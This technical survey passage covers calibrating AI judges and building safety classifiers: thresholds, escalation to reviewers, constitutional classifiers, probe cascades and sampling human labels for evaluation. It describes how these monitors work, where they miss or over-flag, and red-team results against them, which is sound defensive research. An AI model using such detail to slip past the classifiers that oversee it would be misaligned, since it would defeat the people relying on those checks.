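Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues proposed NAPHA in *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (2026). It leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts its output probabilities towards human soft labels, taking account of their entropy. Lyu and colleagues instead correct the judge's internal activations. A small model takes those activations and the judge's initial scores, predicts a correction, and adds it at one of the judge's layers. The small model is trained on individual human ratings but needs none for a new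 case.

Lyu and colleagues tested these methods on 14 benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's probabilities and the human proportions, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 0.83.

| Method | Average over 14 benchmarks | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted judge | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| One setting that softens all probabilities | 0.476 | 0.220 |
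| NAPHA, better version | 0.396 | 0.221 |
| Dirichlet calibration, an older method | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Lyu and colleagues' method | 0.352 | 0.198 |

ChaosNLI is the easiest column to interpret because its proportions come from 100 people per case. With two possible verdicts, a distance of 0.37 is about the gap between a judge that puts 99% on one verdict and people who split 60/40. A distance of 0.20 is about the gap if the judge puts 85% on that verdict instead. Even with the best method, the judge is still overconfident compared with people, and most of the gain on ChaosNLI came from lowering the judge's confidence on every case.

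Retraining some of the judge's weights did slightly better on average, at 0.338, but adjusted about 88 times as many parameters. Lyu and colleagues' method needs access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Corrections learned on one benchmark also transferred poorly to others. The benchmarks mainly cover summaries, dialogue, helpfulness and language understanding. The benchmark closest to safety is a collection of ethical judgments about real-life anecdotes, on which the distance fell from 0.683 to 0.348. A team would need to collect multiple human labels under its own rule before relying on predicted splits.

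### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class

Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a third class. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which an application's policy might differ. The training set had more than 1.19 million examples, but few were controversial, so the developers created that class in four steps:

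1. Split the training data into halves, A and B.
2. Train a strict model and a loose model on half A by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Have both models label half B, and mark a case "controversial" if they conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped to correct errors in the labels.

The report contradicts itself about the second step. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, as expected. It later says that the strict model had extra safe examples and the permissive model had extra unsafe ones. The later passage probably has the two models reversed, so anyone copying the method would need to check which mix makes their own model stricter.

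The method also finds cases near a model's boundary, which may not be the cases that divide people. If stories about colleagues were consistently labeled safe in the original data, both models would probably agree on the office-party story even if the public disagreed about it.

Users can run the finished classifier in strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the 8-billion-parameter version on English prompts.

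| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuard test set | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The Aegis test set labels many controversial prompts as unsafe, while ToxicChat and OpenAI's set are more permissive, so switching one class between safe and unsafe changes the score by about 12 to 15 points.

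Qwen3Guard's reported average of 90.0 uses the better of its two modes on each test set. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival classifier, PolyGuard. On English replies, the strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best rival, so Qwen3Guard's lead there doesn't depend on switching modes.

In an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter version, the classifier averaged 85.8 on the same prompt sets without the third class. With the third class, it averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode, and 89.4 using the better mode for each set. The third class let users change the level of strictness without retraining, but didn't make the classifier more accurate at a fixed level. That flexibility is valuable to an operator who has labelled enough cases to know which mode fits its rule. However, users can also adjust the strictness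 of a two-class model with a numerical score by changing its threshold, and the experiment didn't include that comparison.

### Two boundaries in place of one

The main objection to adding a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe is that annotators will then have two boundaries to disagree about instead of one. The threshold model supports this objection. The table compares two annotators with independent errors, first with one boundary at severity 5 and then with boundaries at 4 and 6.

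| Severity | Two classes: any disagreement | Three classes: any disagreement | Three classes: safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 7 | 4% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 4 or 6 | 27% | 52% | 2% |
| 5 | 50% | 48% | 5% |

Disagreement becomes more common almost everywhere, but nearly all of it is now between neighbouring classes. At severity 5, the annotators give opposite verdicts on 5% of cases instead of 50%.

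*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested whether chatbots abandon their positions under pressure. People and an AI judge labelled replies as holding firm, giving way partly or giving way completely. They agreed less on these three labels than on a choice between holding firm and giving way, but most disagreements were near the "partly" boundary and few were between the extremes.

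That reply to the objection holds only if a dispute between neighbouring classes does less harm than one between opposite verdicts. If the operator blocks everything controversial, the line between safe and controversial determines who gets an answer, and annotators disagree on about half the cases near it. A third class is more useful when it triggers a third action, such as answering the office-party request cautiously by making the colleague fictional.

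## Setting thresholds and escalation in deployed classifiers

The best threshold for a safety classifier depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and it can be far from 50%. The threshold also affects which cases to label, because a label is most likely to change a decision when the case is near the threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking a harmless request costs C_FP (for "false positive"), and answering a harmful one costs C_FN (for "false negative"). On average, blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP and answering costs p × C_FN, so blocking is cheaper when

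p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the operator should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

If an operator blocks requests at a 1% chance of harm, uncertainty sampling, which picks cases with scores near 0.5, would select the wrong cases to label. A label that moves an estimate from 2% to 0.5% changes the decision, but one that moves it from 20% to 80% doesn't, because the system blocks the request either way. About 99 in 100 requests at the threshold are harmless, so annotators will probably agree on most of them. These requests may be clear under the written rule even though the operator's decision to block them is close.

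Harms that differ in severity need different thresholds. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms for one harm and 9,999 for another, the probability thresholds are 10% and 0.01%. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for each category, to catch more high-risk harms and raise fewer false alarms on topics where most requests are legitimate.

The rule also requires probabilities that hold in real traffic. Harmful cases were 20 times as common in the earlier training mixture as in traffic, so a score of about 0.20 corresponds to a 1% chance of harm in traffic. A classifier trained on annotators' labels estimates how likely an annotator is to call a request unsafe, which may differ from how likely the request is to lead to harm.

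Few developers publish how they weigh missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do so in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tests ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, a single miss still counts for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, it counts for about 100 times as much.

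### When escalation pays

The operator can also escalate a case to a signal that takes more resources to get, instead of blocking or answering. Suppose a reviewer is always right, each review is as bad as 0.2 false alarms, and a miss is still as bad as 99 false alarms.

| Chance of harm | Cost of answering | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Answer |
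| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Review |
| 50% | 49.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Review |
| 90% | 89.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Block |

With a review cost of C_R, escalation pays when

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

which here is between about 0.2% and 80%. Within that band, a review saves the most at the 1% threshold, where it saves 0.79 false alarms. At 50% it saves only 0.30, so an operator who can afford few reviews should spend them near 1%.

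Real reviewers make mistakes, so suppose the reviewer clears 10% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones, whatever the classifier's score. The expected loss from a review rises to 0.2 + 9.9p + 0.05(1 − p), and the review band shrinks to between 0.3% and 7%. Above 7%, blocking every request has a lower expected loss than review, because the reviewer would clear some harmful ones. A fallible reviewer is still useful near the threshold but shouldn't overrule high scores.

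### Why confidence has to rank errors well

Escalation can't correct a mistake that never reaches the reviewer. If the classifier estimates that a harmful request has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the system answers it without review. Escalation therefore works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence can help choose which cases people should review. It used about 200 cases from each of seven public safety collections, half of them harmful. Six general language models, most of them small and all from 2024 or earlier, labelled each case and gave a confidence for the label. On average, they were wrong on 26% of all cases and on 15% of the half where they were most confident. If people reviewed the less confident half of 1,000 cases, they would therefore see 185 of the 260 errors and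 miss 75. They would miss 130 by reviewing a random half, and none if the ranking were perfect.

The table compares three of the models. The ranking measure is the model's error rate on the cases not sent for review, averaged over different review shares. If cases were sent for review at random, it would equal the model's overall error rate.

| Model | Overall error rate | Calibration error | Ranking measure | Improvement on random review |
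|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 35% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 24% |

Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. OLMo had the smallest gap of the three models, but its confidence was the least useful for finding errors.

Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. On average, the six models were 94% confident but only 74% accurate. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant. It cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but kept the cases in the same order of confidence, so a team that always reviews the least confident half would review the same cases as before.

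An operator who uses the cost rule still needs a calibrated model. If a model's log-odds are three times too extreme, a request that it gives a 0.1% chance of harm really has a 9% chance, so the system would answer a request it should escalate. The operator needs calibration to place the escalation band correctly, but how many of the errors fall inside the band depends on how well the model ranks requests.

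Kramár and colleagues tested escalation from a probe, a very small model that reads the internal activations of the chatbot it protects. The probe decided alone when its score was below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and a prompted language model decided the cases in between. With about 8% of cases sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Beyond some point, escalating more cases made the results worse, presumably because Flash overruled the probe's correct verdicts, as the calculation for a fallible reviewer predicts.

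They also found that the best band extends further on one side of the decision threshold than on the other. In the worked example, with a perfect reviewer, the band extends 1.6 units of log-odds below the 1% threshold and 6.0 above it.

### How Anthropic builds constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

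1. People write a constitution that lists forbidden and permitted content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or producing certain chemicals, and permits school chemistry and explanations of common medicines.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for every category on both lists. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Automated tools translate and reword the examples to add variety.
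4. Anthropic trains one classifier on requests and another on replies. The reply classifier updates its score with every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.
5. The developers try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that catches the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms.

When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from the permitted list, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same false-alarm limits.

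In the 2025 system, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat. The limit was 5% on single requests from WildChat and 5 additional percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

This method doesn't specify how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but every threshold implies a ratio. If a share p of the cases right at the threshold are harmful, the operator is acting as if one miss were as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. A team can estimate p by labeling a sample of those cases. If 2% are harmful, the ratio is 49 false alarms to one miss, and an operator who thinks a miss is worse than that should lower the threshold.

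An early prototype of the classifier system refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The improved 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and used 23.7% more compute. It refused more than 95% of a set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without the classifiers.

### Two systems from January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two later systems that both use escalation. Each has a first stage that uses little compute and checks all traffic, and a second stage based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that checks only what the first one flags.

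| | Two-stage cascade | Probe-first system |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| First stage | Small language model | Probe |
| Traffic sent to the second stage | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Final score for escalated cases | Second stage only | Weighted average of both stages |
| Share of traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Added computing cost (older design = 100) | 27.8 | 3.5 |

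On a service with a million exchanges a day, the probe-first system would escalate about 55,000 and refuse about 500. People could read the 500 refused exchanges, but only a model could check the 55,000 escalated ones while users wait.

In the cascade, the second stage can't catch anything that the first one lets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. They could accept many false alarms because a flag at that stage only triggers a second check.

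The probe-first system averages the scores from its two stages, a probe and a Haiku classifier, because they make different mistakes. On known attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than a second language model's were. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also worked better than combining the two language models, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

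The paper compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but much of that drop may come from different thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and set its thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system's main advantage over this rebuilt version is that it uses less compute.

There is also little evidence that the probe-first system resists attacks better than the cascade. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the probe-first system and five in 569,000 on the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 1.7 serious weaknesses.

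### What these tests show about borderline cases

The headline results come from ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless, and from red-teaming exercises, where people tried to get past the safeguards on a few plainly harmful questions (ten in 2025 and eight in 2026). Neither kind of test shows how a classifier handles borderline requests.

According to the appendices to the 2025 paper, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions while catching the same share of attacks.

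They also ran the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The chatbot refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times what they added on ordinary traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct, because the filter selected conversations about chemistry without excluding harmful ones.

An overall flag rate can hide false alarms of this kind. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic, blocking 3.4% of it would add only 0.034 percentage points to the overall rate, or fewer than two conversations in a sample of 5,000.

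The 2026 paper reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, but gives no figures. All the classifiers had the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, so equal flag rates on general traffic evidently don't guarantee equal rates on scientific requests.

Google DeepMind's study has better data. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a past data breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.1% of these look-alikes. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. If the errors were independent, a security researcher who sent 20 look-alikes would have a 75% chance of triggering at least one false alarm from the probe.

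Kramár and colleagues deliberately accept some of these errors. Their test score gives look-alikes a weight of 2, compared with 50 for ordinary prompts, and they did not use look-alikes to choose the probe's threshold.

Even these tests leave out the hardest cases, which are requests that specialists disagree on, such as the question about the father's sleeping tablet. A chemist would call the exam questions harmless, and experts had already labelled the cybersecurity requests, so both are fairly clear to a specialist even though they are difficult for a classifier.

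### Training on harmless look-alikes

Anthropic and *HaloGuard 1.0* seem to give opposite advice about training on borderline harmless examples. For Anthropic's improved 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues left out one source of training data because its "benign" examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisy. In HaloGuard's data, 48% of the 1.26 million records are harmless requests close to a forbidden topic.

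The two approaches are compatible, because a request can be close to a harmful one in wording but far from it in meaning. HaloGuard's developers pair each harmful subcategory with a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, a request for help setting a fire might be paired with a question about how investigators detect arson. A separate check rejects or rewrites any counterpart that starts to give usable instructions. The counterparts therefore have fairly reliable labels, unlike the examples that Anthropic left out.

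HaloGuard's developers also distinguish false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from false alarms on everyday requests, and use different training data to reduce each. In their main results, which combine the two kinds, the smaller model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones across seven public test sets. In a multilingual evaluation, it flagged 22% of harmless prompts in English and 69% in Indic languages. An operator should therefore check a threshold separately in each language.

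The developers then reviewed 1,420 apparent errors against their own constitution. They decided that the test set's label was wrong for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms, which lowered the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. If they are right, an operator who relied on the original labels would overestimate how much harm gets through and might set the threshold too low. But the review covered only cases where the model and the label disagreed, so any harmful request that both wrongly marked as safe would still count as correctly classified.

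### Responses between answering and blocking

HaloGuard leaves the response to the operator, who can allow or block a request, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify it, log it or have a person review it. A "controversial" verdict from Qwen3Guard could trigger the same responses. Asking for clarification suits requests that lack context. For example, if a user asks how to hide a tablet in food, the chatbot can ask who the tablet is for.

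Another option is to answer with a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A legitimate user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and a malicious user gets less help.

The cost rule can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose a worse answer costs a legitimate user 0.1 false alarms, and the weaker model's help to a malicious user costs 20 instead of 99. Routing then costs 20p + 0.1(1 − p). If no reviewer is available, it is the cheapest response when the chance of harm is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. With the perfect reviewer from earlier, all four responses have a place:

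| Chance of harm | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13% | Answer normally |
| 0.13% to 0.5% | Route to the weaker model |
| 0.5% to 80% | Review |
| Above 80% | Block |

Routing stops being useful if the weaker model is nearly as helpful to a malicious user as the stronger one. If the loss from its help is 90 instead of 20, routing never has the lowest expected loss, even without a reviewer. The operator should therefore label some of the weaker model's replies to harmful requests before choosing any thresholds.

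## Dividing human labels in an evaluation

A team may want to estimate how often harm occurs in real traffic, measure how accurate a signal is near the rule's boundary, or find out which of several systems is best. Each goal requires labels on different cases, so the team should decide what it wants to know before dividing its labels.

Suppose an AI judge and a safety classifier both review 10,000 random exchanges from a chatbot's traffic. They agree that 9,000 are safe and 200 are unsafe, and they disagree on the other 800. If people labelled all of them, they would find harm in 0.5% of the agreed-safe exchanges, 40% of the disputed ones and 95% of the agreed-unsafe ones. That makes 45 + 320 + 190 = 555 harmful exchanges, a rate of 5.55%.

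A test set of only the split exchanges can't give this rate, because it leaves out the other 9,200. If 2% of the agreed-safe exchanges were harmful instead of 0.5%, the overall rate would be 6.9%, but the test set would give the same result.

The split exchanges are the ones to label if the team wants to know which signal to trust when the two disagree. If all 500 labels go to them, the standard error of the 40% figure is about 2.2 percentage points. A random sample of 500 from all traffic would include only about 40 split exchanges, which would raise the standard error to 7.7 points.

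Labels on disagreements are also enough to compare the error rates of two classifiers on the same traffic. Where the classifiers give the same verdict, they are right or wrong together, so the difference between their error rates doesn't change. Suppose they disagree on 400 of the 10,000 exchanges, and people side with the first classifier on 240 and with the second on 160. The first classifier's error rate is then 0.8 percentage points lower, whatever the right answers are on the other 9,600. Both classifiers could still be poor, because these labels don't measure either one's overall error rate.

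### Neyman allocation

To estimate the overall rate, the team can sample each group separately and weight the results by group size, as it would for a disagreement map. If W is a stratum's share of the traffic and n the number of labels it gets, then

variance of the estimate = Σ W² × S² / n

Here S is the standard deviation of the labels within the stratum. If a fraction p of the cases are labeled harmful, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0 when every case has the same label and highest, at 0.5, when half are harmful.

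One more label in a stratum lowers the variance by about W² × S² / n². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, the team can improve the estimate by moving a label. The best division makes the gains equal, so W × S / n has to be the same in every stratum. For a total budget of L labels, this gives the rule known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

labels for a stratum = L × (N × S) / Σ(N × S)

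where N is the number of cases in the stratum. The table applies the rule to 500 labels.

| | Agreed safe | Split | Agreed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges (N) | 9,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Rate of harm | 0.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Standard deviation (S) | 0.071 | 0.490 | 0.218 |
| N × S | 635 | 392 | 44 |
| Labels, proportional to size | 450 | 40 | 10 |
| Labels, Neyman allocation | 297 | 183 | 20 |

Neyman allocation gives split exchanges more than four times as many labels as proportional sampling does, but 63% of the labels still go to exchanges on which the signals agree. Labels vary little within the agreed-safe group, but the group is so large that a small error in its rate has a big effect on the total.

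The standard error of the overall rate is 1.02 points for a simple random sample of 500, 0.70 for proportional sampling and 0.48 for Neyman allocation. These figures ignore a small gain from sampling a finite pool without repeats. A simple random sample would need about 2,300 labels to match Neyman allocation.

In this example, the team could lower the typical error slightly further, to about 0.4 points, by putting all 500 labels on the split exchanges and assuming that the signals are right wherever they agree. But most of that error is a bias of 0.35 points, which the team couldn't detect from the 500 labels. If 2% of the agreed-safe exchanges were harmful, the bias would be 1.7 points, and the team still couldn't detect it.

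### When the guesses about variation are wrong

Neyman allocation depends on each stratum's standard deviation, which the team has to guess before it has labels. A moderately wrong guess raises the standard error only slightly. If the team guesses that 0.1% of agreed-safe exchanges are harmful when the true figure is 0.5%, the standard error rises from 0.48 to 0.52 points. But if it guesses 0.01%, the agreed-safe group gets only 86 labels and the standard error rises to 0.72 points, slightly higher than with proportional sampling.

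Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show how this can happen with real data. They used three collections of human preferences between chatbot replies, and answers from 19 question-answering systems, which people had checked against the cited evidence. Because every item already had a human label, they could reveal a quarter of the labels and compare the estimate with the true average. They sorted items into ten strata by an automatic score, then divided the labels among the strata according to how much variation the scores predicted in each.

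Compared with proportional sampling, this rule reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true figure) for 13 of the 19 systems. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The largest reduction was for a system whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation, so labels there were wasted. The largest increase was for a system whose highest-scoring answers had scores of almost 1. The rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five, but people found that the evidence supported only 77% of its answers.

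The automatic scores were often too confident for this purpose. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that the error grew in 26 of 27 tests when they made the predicted probabilities more extreme, and shrank in 20 when they moved the probabilities closer together. A safety team with results from an earlier audit should therefore base its guesses on those, since an AI judge may be confident even in strata where it is often wrong.

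Another way to limit the damage is to stay closer to proportional sampling. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, do this when they estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark. A smaller model answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers match form one stratum, and the rest go into four more according to how much the answers vary. The labels follow

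labels for a stratum ∝ N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Every stratum gets at least one label. Across four benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of simple random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, for an average saving of 22.9%. On one of them, 144 labels did the work of 200.

The added 0.75 keeps the allocation close to proportional. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain stratum. With the true rates of harm from the worked example, the same formula gives 431, 58 and 11 labels and a standard error of 0.61 points. That is better than proportional sampling but gives up much of the possible gain. The benchmarks had no rare harms and their answers could be checked by a program, so a safety team should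 probably use a smaller offset.

A simple compromise is to average the proportional and Neyman allocations. With accurate guesses, this gives 374, 111 and 15 labels and a standard error of 0.51 points. With the bad guess of 0.01%, it gives 268, 206 and 26 labels and a standard error of 0.48 points. The compromise keeps nearly all the benefit of Neyman allocation in the first case and avoids the loss in the second.

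The team could also use some of its labels for a pilot and divide the rest based on the results, but this works poorly when harm is rare. A proportional pilot of 100 labels would put 90 on agreed-safe exchanges, and 64% of the time it would find no harm there. If the team then collects few further labels for that stratum, the estimate will stay too low. If the pilot overestimates harm, the team will collect more labels, which will reduce the error. The final estimate is therefore biased downwards.

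Liu, Zou and colleagues tested pilots that used at least a fifth of the budget. On all 19 question-answering systems, allocations learned from the pilot alone did worse than allocations based only on the scores. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the scores alone on 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data. Even then, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true figure only 88% to 94% of the time.

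### Correcting an AI judge's verdicts

An AI judge can review all 10,000 exchanges cheaply, but its rate of "unsafe" verdicts may be too high or too low. In prediction-powered inference, the team uses human labels on a random sample to measure that error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate as

rate = average of f over all N cases − average of (f − y) over the n labelled cases

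Here f is the judge's verdict or its estimated probability of harm, and y is the human label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the judge flags 7% of all exchanges. On 500 labelled exchanges, it flags 35 and people flag 28, so its rate is 1.4 points too high. Subtracting this from 7% gives a corrected estimate of 5.6%.

The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

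Since N is much larger than n, the interval's width depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary. A judge that is nearly always right gives a narrow interval with few labels. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

The correction keeps the estimate valid even with a bad judge, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the judge's predictions have to be independent of the labelled data. If a team fine-tunes its judge on the same 500 labels, the judge will look more accurate on those exchanges than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

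A bad judge can also make the interval wider than one based on human labels alone. Suppose a judge catches every harmful exchange but flags 10% of the harmless ones. If the team ignores the small second term under the square root, the standard error is 1.31 points, compared with 1.02 without the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, λ, which the method chooses from the data. For an average, the estimate becomes

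rate = average of y + λ × (average of f over all cases − average of f over labelled cases)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For the judge with 10% false alarms, the best weight is about 0.37, and the standard error falls to 0.84.

A different approach is to model how the judge makes mistakes. If θ is the true rate of harm, the judge's flag rate is

flag rate = false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × θ

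A team that knows the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate can solve this for θ. With a flag rate of 7%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, θ is 5.7%. It falls to 4.6% if the false-alarm rate is really 3%, or rises to 6.4% if instead the hit rate is really 80%. A one-point error in the false-alarm rate therefore changes θ more here than a ten-point error in the hit rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for its own method when failures are rare.

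That method estimates θ and the judge's two rates together, but restricts those rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. On SafeRLHF, a collection of chatbot replies with safety labels, it reduced mean squared error by about 9% compared with other leading methods. A version that sorted cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. The method introduces a small bias, which would be larger if the range excluded the judge's true rates. More verdicts from the judge would not remove this bias.

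### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the correction with a choice of which cases to label. Each case gets its own probability π of receiving a human label, and the estimate is

rate = average over all cases of [f + (y − f) × ξ/π]

where ξ is 1 if a person labelled the case and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π makes up for the cases that nobody labelled. If a case had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, any error that a person finds in it counts 20 times. Giving every case the same π leads back to prediction-powered inference.

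The variance of this estimate is

variance = (1/N) × [variance of y + average of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]

The second term is smallest when cases with large expected errors get a high π. Zrnic and Candès therefore make π proportional to the model's uncertainty, which for yes-or-no labels they define as

u = 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that the label is 1. In their experiments, the method saved over 80% of the labels that standard methods needed in the best case.

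When harm is rare, however, this definition can move too many labels to the uncertain cases. Suppose a model gives each exchange in the worked example its group's true chance of harm, and f is the more likely verdict. The rule would assign about 60 labels to the agreed-safe group, 427 to the split group and 13 to the agreed-unsafe group. Each harmful exchange that annotators found in the agreed-safe group would count 150 times and raise the estimated rate by 1.5 points. The standard error would be 0.87 points, the same as if every exchange had an equal chance of being labeled.

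The two are equal whenever the model's probabilities are accurate and f is a yes-or-no verdict. The variance depends on squared errors, so the best π is proportional to the square root of the chance that f is wrong, while u is proportional to the chance itself. Using the square root divides the labels into about 268, 213 and 19, and the standard error falls to 0.54 points. This is similar to Neyman allocation, which also uses a square root.

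*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that inaccurate uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals, and proposes a more robust way of sampling. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smooth rule that converts uncertainty scores into the probability of labeling each case, which makes the method less sensitive to noise in individual scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that two methods with separate weights for each case did no better than simple random sampling on their benchmarks. The smaller model was often confident about questions that were hard for the larger model. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so any that were selected got very large weights. The researchers therefore group cases into strata and give every case in a stratum the same weight.

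### What correction adds after stratification

Stratification and correction use the same information. Suppose the team takes a simple random sample of 500 and corrects the estimate, with f set to the rate of harm in each exchange's group. The remaining errors, f − y, reflect only the variation within each group. The standard error is 0.70 points, the same as for proportional sampling without correction. If the team already samples by group, this correction changes nothing.

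Liu, Zou and colleagues found nearly the same thing in practice. Without strata, correcting the estimate reduced mean squared error by 4% to 38% on the preference data, depending on the method and data set. After they sorted the items into ten strata by score, even the best possible linear correction, which they calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests. Corrections fitted from the sampled labels sometimes made the estimate slightly worse.

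The sorting itself helped much more. On the preference data, the mean squared error without score strata was 7% to 62% higher than with them, and for one question-answering system it was almost three times as high. Random scores gave no such benefit.

Some active methods also look less impressive in this comparison. An adaptation of the robust sampling method beat the same method with equal label probabilities on 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat proportional sampling within score strata on only four. It controlled only the expected number of labels, so it went over budget in about 48% of runs.

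Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling in five to ten score strata, or fewer if labels are scarce, and taking a weighted average of the human labels. A team estimating a rare harm has more reason to depart from proportional sampling. In the worked example, the variance within the split group is 48 times that within the agreed-safe group. The halfway allocation is a reasonable way to use that difference without relying on it too much.

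### How many labels an evaluation needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the problem around and asks how many human reviews are needed for a given precision. Suppose n* reviews would be enough without a judge, the judge rates N items, and a random subset of these also gets a human review. If ρ² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the best prediction of them from the judge's ratings, solving Kim's variance formula gives

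reviews needed = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

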